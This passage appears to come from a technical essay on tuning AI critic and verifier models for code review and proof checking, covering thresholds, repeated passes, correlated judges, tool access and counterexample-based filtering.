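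The simplest way to move the threshold is to tell the critic what to report. Trębacz and colleagues gave their reviewers guidelines that ranged from reporting only "the most critical and certain breaking issues" to sharing as many findings as possible. The broader guidelines produced a higher hit rate, which engineers call recall, and lower precision. Developers can write their own guidelines for a whole project or for one part of it, so a payment system can get a more searching review than a prototype. (The setting λ in CriticGPT's search did a similar job.)

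Other experiments suggest that instructions are an unreliable way to set the threshold. When Cacioli gave small models cautious instructions for answering trivia questions, their criterion moved by at most 0.11, their sensitivity fell by 0.11 to 0.25, and they refused to answer 8 to 11% of the time. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested models that check whether bibliographic references are genuine. Changing only the wording of the prompt moved a model's false-alarm rate by 10 to 37 percentage points, though the ranking of the models barely changed. A team can use instructions to move the threshold, but it has to measure how far the threshold moved.

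Temperature looks like a more precise control because it is a number, but it mainly changes how random the verdicts are. Suppose a critic gives its verdict immediately, and x is its log-odds that the work is flawed. At temperature T, it objects with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-x/T}}$$

If x is 2, raising T from 1 to 2 lowers the chance of an objection from 88% to 73%. If x is −2, the same change raises it from 12% to 27%. Raising T therefore produces fewer objections to clearly flawed work and more to clearly sound work, while the chance of an objection at x = 0 stays at 50%.

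If a critic reasons before its verdict, changing the temperature also changes the reasoning, which is a further problem. Cacioli studied the equivalent problem in question answering, with 168,000 answers from three models at seven temperatures. In experiments on people, researchers can shift the criterion by changing the payment for each kind of error, without changing the picture or sound being judged. But changing a language model's temperature may change the answer it writes, and therefore what is being judged.

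For the base version of Llama 3, raising the temperature from 0.1 to 2.0 moved the criterion c from −2.5 to −1.4, as a criterion control should. But the area under the ROC curve also rose, from 0.75 to 0.86, while the share of right answers fell from 59% to 34%. The area rose because the probabilities the model gave to its right and wrong answers moved further apart, not because it had learned anything. These were small models and not critics, so the numbers won't carry over, but the explanation should still apply.

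A cut-off on the critic's score is a cleaner control. If the critic gives each item a probability of being flawed, the team can set the cut-off for objections at 30% or 70% without changing any of the probabilities. The critic's sensitivity, meaning its ability to tell flawed items from sound ones, stays the same.

The cut-off may need resetting when the generator changes. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, compared how 19 reward models scored wrong mathematics answers from a larger and a smaller Llama model. With the same cut-off for both generators, 16 reward models accepted the larger model's wrong answers more often. Only 9 did so after Iyengar reset the cut-off for each generator so that 90% of its right answers passed. The reward models had seemed worse at judging the larger model only because they gave higher scores to its right and wrong answers alike.

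### Rejecting on a single objection

A critic can also check the same work several times. The designer then has to decide how many objections should cause a rejection. Under the strictest rule, one is enough. If each pass objects to a share f of sound work, and the passes are independent, then k passes reject

$$1 - (1-f)^k$$

of sound work. With a false-alarm rate of 5% per pass, 8 passes reject 34% of sound work and 64 passes reject 96%. In return, 8 passes catch 99.6% of flaws that a single pass would catch half the time.

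The next table compares other rules for the same critic, still assuming independent passes.

| Rule | Sound work rejected | Flawed work caught |
|---|---|---|
| One pass | 5% | 50% |
| At least 1 objection in 8 | 34% | 99.6% |
| At least 2 objections in 8 | 6% | 96% |
| At least 5 objections in 8 (a majority) | almost 0% | 36% |

Majority voting makes this critic worse at finding flaws, because it amplifies whatever most passes do, and most passes don't reliably find a flaw this hard to see. Requiring two objections looks much better than either extreme, because it catches nearly every flaw with barely more false alarms than a single pass. In this idealised case, repeated checking raises sensitivity, and the required number of objections sets the criterion.

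Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, tested the one-objection rule on olympiad proofs that experts had graded. The critic's results improved steadily as they added passes, whereas majority voting hardly changed them. Their best version starts with a check of the whole proof. If that finds nothing, the critic checks each half separately, then each quarter, and it stops at the first error. A proof gets at most seven checks if this goes on for three rounds, and an obviously flawed one may need only the first. (They report that the DeepSeekMath-V2 workflow checks each candidate proof 64 times, though a system that runs 64 passes doesn't have to reject on one objection.)

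### When checks repeat each other's mistakes

The formula applies only if the passes are independent, but in practice a critic often makes the same mistake on every pass. Kong and colleagues ran their trained proof critic eight times and accepted a proof only if all eight passes did. One pass rejected 18.6% of sound proofs, and the eight together rejected 20.6% and caught 85.0% of flawed proofs. Eight independent passes would have rejected 81% of sound proofs and caught nearly every flawed one.

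The correlation made the strict rule much safer than the formula implies, but much less useful. The table compares this result with two others. The values of d' and c come from the two rates, and the 66% comes from a combined score that Huang and colleagues report.

| Critic and rule | Flawed work caught | Sound work rejected | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kong and colleagues' critic, one objection in 8 passes | 77% → 85% | 19% → 21% | 1.6 → 1.9 | 0.1 → −0.1 |
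| GPT-5-mini, one objection in up to 7 checks of a proof and its parts | 66% → 82% | 8% → 15% | 1.8 → 1.9 | 0.5 → 0.1 |
| Model judges of mathematics answers, majority of 9 calls | 49% → 47% | 7% → 5% | 1.5 → 1.6 | 0.8 → 0.9 |

The seven checks mostly moved GPT-5-mini's threshold, which was still worth doing because the critic had been too lenient. Kong and colleagues' critic gained more in sensitivity, but they tested it on only 94 proofs, so the change amounts to a few verdicts. With all eight passes, it did better than a single pass by GPT-5.5, which rejected 37% of the sound proofs and caught 80% of the flawed ones.

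Some of the apparent false alarms in these figures are correct objections. Huang and colleagues reviewed 20 of GPT-5's apparent false alarms by hand and found that 9 identified a critical error the graders had missed, 9 concerned minor errors, and 2 were baseless. For the much smaller Qwen3-30B, 18 of 20 were baseless. A rule that lets one objection decide the verdict therefore suits a strong critic better than a weak one.

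The last row of the table comes from Iyengar, who drew each verdict at random from eight different model judges. At least six of the eight accepted the same wrong answer in a third of cases, and a majority vote repeats those errors. Iyengar proves that, with enough candidate answers, majority voting lowers the share of accepted answers that are right if and only if it increases the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of right ones. On these mathematics problems, the factors were 1.05 for wrong answers and 1.03 for right ones, and the extra calls made almost no difference to how often the system submitted a right answer. On difficult science questions, majority voting accepted fewer wrong answers and more right ones, and with 16 candidates the system was right 3.3 percentage points more often.

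Using different models helps less than one might hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. The number of independent judges that would carry the same information is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

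where k is the number of judges and $\bar{\phi}$ is the average correlation. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6 independent ones. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, and on a second set of sentences the best member beat the panel by 6.5 points. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result for ten judges, which were worth 3.5 independent ones. Changing the model family, the style of the prompt or the training seed did not remove the shared errors.

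A vote also can't correct a bias that most of the voters share. *Aggregating LLM-Based Weak Verifiers for Spatial Layout Generation* (2026) combined checkers that a model had written from examples containing very few good layouts. On the four tasks where these checkers accepted fewer than a third of good layouts on average, simple majority voting was the worst or second-worst way to combine them.

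False alarms can be even more concentrated when a model writes a program to check the work. In *VerifierBench* (2026), 88 to 96% of each model's false alarms came from programs that rejected every test case of their task, good or bad. Running such a program again is pointless, but testing it on a single known-good example before use would expose the problem. This may be the remedy that takes the least effort.

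### Strictness and second attempts

A rejection does less harm when the generator can try again. Suppose 80% of its answers are right, and each check wrongly rejects 5% of the right answers and catches half of the wrong ones. If the system retries until one check accepts an answer, it needs 1.2 attempts on average, and 12% of accepted answers are wrong. If eight independent checks must all accept, it needs 1.9 attempts on average, but only about 0.15% of accepted answers are wrong. These figures follow from a theorem in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026), under which the expected number of attempts is one divided by the chance that an attempt passes every check.

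The calculation fails if the critic always rejects sound answers to a particular problem, because retrying then can't get a sound answer accepted. It also doesn't apply if there is only one attempt. Iyengar examined an agent that repairs real software and a model that estimates the probability that each repair is right. With one attempt per problem, submitting only repairs with a probability above 50% lowered the share of problems solved from 32.5% to 25.1%. The filter had therefore discarded about 23% of the correct repairs, and the agent had no further attempts to replace them. Iyengar's planning method selected no filter for one attempt, a lenient one for two, and a stricter one for four or more. Those settings suit a benchmark, which gives no credit for withholding a bad repair, but a hospital might well prefer no repair to a wrong one.

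### A critic with no memory of earlier rounds

A critic that reviews several versions of the same work may be swayed by its own earlier comments. *ProofCouncil* (Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed to guard against this. An author model writes and revises a proof, and a critic reviews each version. The critic remembers its previous reviews, but the system resets it every three rounds. If a critic that remembers earlier reviews accepts the proof, a fresh critic has to accept it too.

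The system attempted ten research problems in the FirstProof competition, and expert referees judged six of its proofs correct up to minor revisions. On one other problem, the critic with a memory accepted intermediate versions seven times, but the fresh critic rejected them all. The referees also found that proof incomplete, so the second check worked as intended.

Requiring two acceptances couldn't stop the critic from wrongly rejecting a proof, because it only makes acceptance harder. On another problem, the critic rejected the proof at every stage, although the referees judged the result correct up to minor revisions. A system that released only the proofs its critic accepted would have lost one of its six successes. The critic's objections may have been true, since the proof did need small changes, but if so, it misjudged how serious the problems were.

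On a third problem, the critic accepted a proof that relied on a technical assertion the proof's references didn't support. The researchers later gave that proof to GPT-5.5-Pro, the model behind the critic. It partly identified the weak point but recommended only minor revisions. Once given a human solution, it recommended major revisions. Because the model was too lenient with this proof and too strict with another, moving its threshold could have corrected only one of the errors.

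The system cost about $350 per problem. A single query to GPT-5.5-Pro cost about $12 and solved four of the nine problems on which the two could be compared.

### Access to the whole project

Better evidence can reduce false alarms without causing more misses. Earlier code reviewers often saw only the lines that a change added or removed, perhaps with a little surrounding code. If a change renames a function, those lines don't show whether another file still uses the old name. A reviewer can either ignore that possibility or guess, and guessing produces false alarms.

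Trębacz and colleagues gave GPT-5 access to the whole project and let it run code. With both, the model caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms, which changing the threshold alone could not have done. Training a model specifically for code review improved the results further. When software engineers judged comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects, they found that the specially trained reviewer made fewer incorrect or unimportant ones. These judgments are uncertain, because Trębacz reports that even experienced engineers struggle to assess comments on code they don't maintain.

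Giving the reviewer more computation also seems to help. In a test on bugs that people had already confirmed, the reviewer caught a large share of the serious ones with a small fraction of the computation used to write the code. Extra computation mostly reduced false alarms and made the reviewer's confidence more accurate. But the test couldn't show whether any new problems the reviewer reported were real.

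Tools can also increase false alarms if the critic misreads what they return. In *HALLMARK*, GPT-5.1 without tools caught 84% of faulty references and rejected 41% of genuine ones. When it could search several databases, these rates rose to 97% and 48%. Its d' rose from 1.2 to 1.9, so the searches provided useful evidence, but its c fell from −0.4 to −0.9, which means it also became more inclined to reject. The model tended to reject a reference as soon as one database had no record of it, although every database lacks some genuine papers. Access to a checking tool more than tripled Claude Sonnet 4.6's false-alarm rate.

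A two-stage system avoided this problem. A conventional program first sorted the references into genuine, faulty and uncertain, and Sonnet examined only the uncertain ones. The system caught 99% of faulty references and rejected 3.7% of genuine ones. If 2% of references were faulty, about 35% of its objections would be right, compared with under 5% when Sonnet had unrestricted use of the same program. The researchers treat this as an upper bound because they developed the program alongside the test.

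### What developers do with the comments

Inside OpenAI, authors change their code after 52.7% of the deployed reviewer's comments, and more than 80% of reactions to its comments are positive. It comments on 36% of the changes written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Authors act on 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on changes written by people.

The figures suggest that developers often consider the reviewer's comments worth acting on, but acting on a comment doesn't prove that it was right. An author may make a harmless change because that is quicker than arguing, especially if Codex writes the change. Trębacz's hour of investigation also shows that an ignored comment isn't necessarily wrong. If only a code change counts as a positive response, 47% of the reviewer's comments are effective false positives. Google's limit for conventional tools was much stricter,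 at less than 10%.

Trębacz and colleagues also report that fewer of the changes developers merge now need a bug fix later. This is a much better sign than the share of comments that people act on, because it measures an outcome that code review is meant to improve. But they give no figure or comparison group, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from the reviewer.

Over-reliance is a risk here too. Trębacz has already seen developers begin to depend on the reviewer to verify their code. The reviewer and the coding agent use the same underlying model, so they may well miss the same problems.

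### Running the proposed fix

When a critic proposes a fix, a program can use it to test the objection. Jin and Chen describe such a filter in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*. If the critic rejects a program and supplies a corrected version, the filter runs both on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o writes from the requirement. There are four main outcomes:

- **Both versions pass and give the same outputs.** The fix changed nothing that matters, so the filter accepts the original.
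- **The original passes and the fix fails.** The fix would have broken the program, so the filter accepts the original.
- **The original fails and the fix passes.** The objection was justified, so the rejection stands.
- **Both versions fail the extra tests.** The filter falls back on the benchmark's tests and lets the critic reconsider up to twice. If that settles nothing, the original verdict stands.

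A critic that wrongly predicts the averaging function will crash on an empty list might add a second check for empty lists. The original and the revised function would both return 0 for an empty list and the same averages for everything else, so the filter would discard the critic's objection.

Averaged over five models, the filter cut false alarms from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval, from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP, and from 51.0% to 24.0% on QuixBugs. Misses on HumanEval rose from 3.7% to 4.6%. The HumanEval averages correspond to a rise in d' from about 1.7 to 2.7, so the filter made the critics much better at telling buggy code from correct code, not just more lenient. Misses rose most on QuixBugs, by up to 2.5 percentage points, because its tests are often too shallow to expose a bug.

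These results probably flatter the filter. The benchmark's tests are close to being an answer key, since the programs labeled correct should pass them. A team with tests that good would run them first and might not need the critic's verdict at all. (The MBPP figures are especially doubtful, given the faults that Farrag found in that collection.)

Comparing the two versions works in more cases, because it needs only inputs, not the right outputs. If the original and the fix behave identically on thousands of inputs, the objection probably doesn't matter in practice. The comparison also avoids the mistake of the Codex agent in Farrag's study, which usually ran only its own fix. But it can miss a real flaw when the critic rightly rejects the code for the wrong reason. Suppose the averaging function really rounds its results down, and the critic again complains about empty lists. The needless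 fix leaves the rounding error in place, so both versions give the same wrong averages, and a filter without other tests would accept the flawed function.

### Demanding a counterexample

A stricter rule is to count an objection only if the critic demonstrates the flaw. Jin and Chen suggest that a critic should cite the exact part of the requirement that the program breaks and give an input that produces a wrong output. In almost half of the false alarms in their study, the critic claimed faulty logic, often without any such example. A critic that claims the averaging function crashes on an empty list would have to supply the list, and running the function on it would refute the claim in a fraction of a second.

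In OpenAI's formula, a counterexample makes human verification easy and moves the probability that the comment is correct close to 0 or 1. *ProofCouncil* similarly used a separate agent that could run calculations, and in several cases this agent found counterexamples to claims in a draft proof. The agent was most useful when the draft contained specific claims that it could check in isolation.

The drawback is that some real flaws will go unreported, and how many depends on what kind of demonstration is possible. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* measured this for three kinds of evidence. Public software tests, whose failures always indicate a real error, caught 82 to 91% of wrong programs. Checks of the explicit rules of logic puzzles were equally trustworthy but caught only 35 to 56% of wrong answers. A model that searched mathematics solutions for a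 specific error was almost always right when it reported one, but it caught only about a tenth of the wrong solutions. That low rate is probably due in part to the model checking solutions from its own model family, whose mistakes it may have shared.

Some flaws have no counterexample. If the unsupported assertion that *ProofCouncil*'s critic accepted is true, no example can contradict it, but the proof still has a gap. A program can give the right output for every input and still be too badly organised to change safely. Other flaws have counterexamples that are hard to produce. Two parts of a program may interfere with each other only when they run within a millisecond of one another, and a security hole may appear only on a server with unusual settings. A critic that had to demonstrate every flaw could not report these flaws, which include some of the most serious ones.

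If a program can't test an objection, a second model can check it, as in the meta-verification that Shao and colleagues used for proofs, though that model can also be wrong. Better-organised evidence, like the labels in the restaurant study, also gives the critic less reason to guess. Jin and Chen also suggest having the critic separate possible risks from confirmed violations. An automatic gate could then block work only for confirmed violations, while a person decides which possible risks to investigate.
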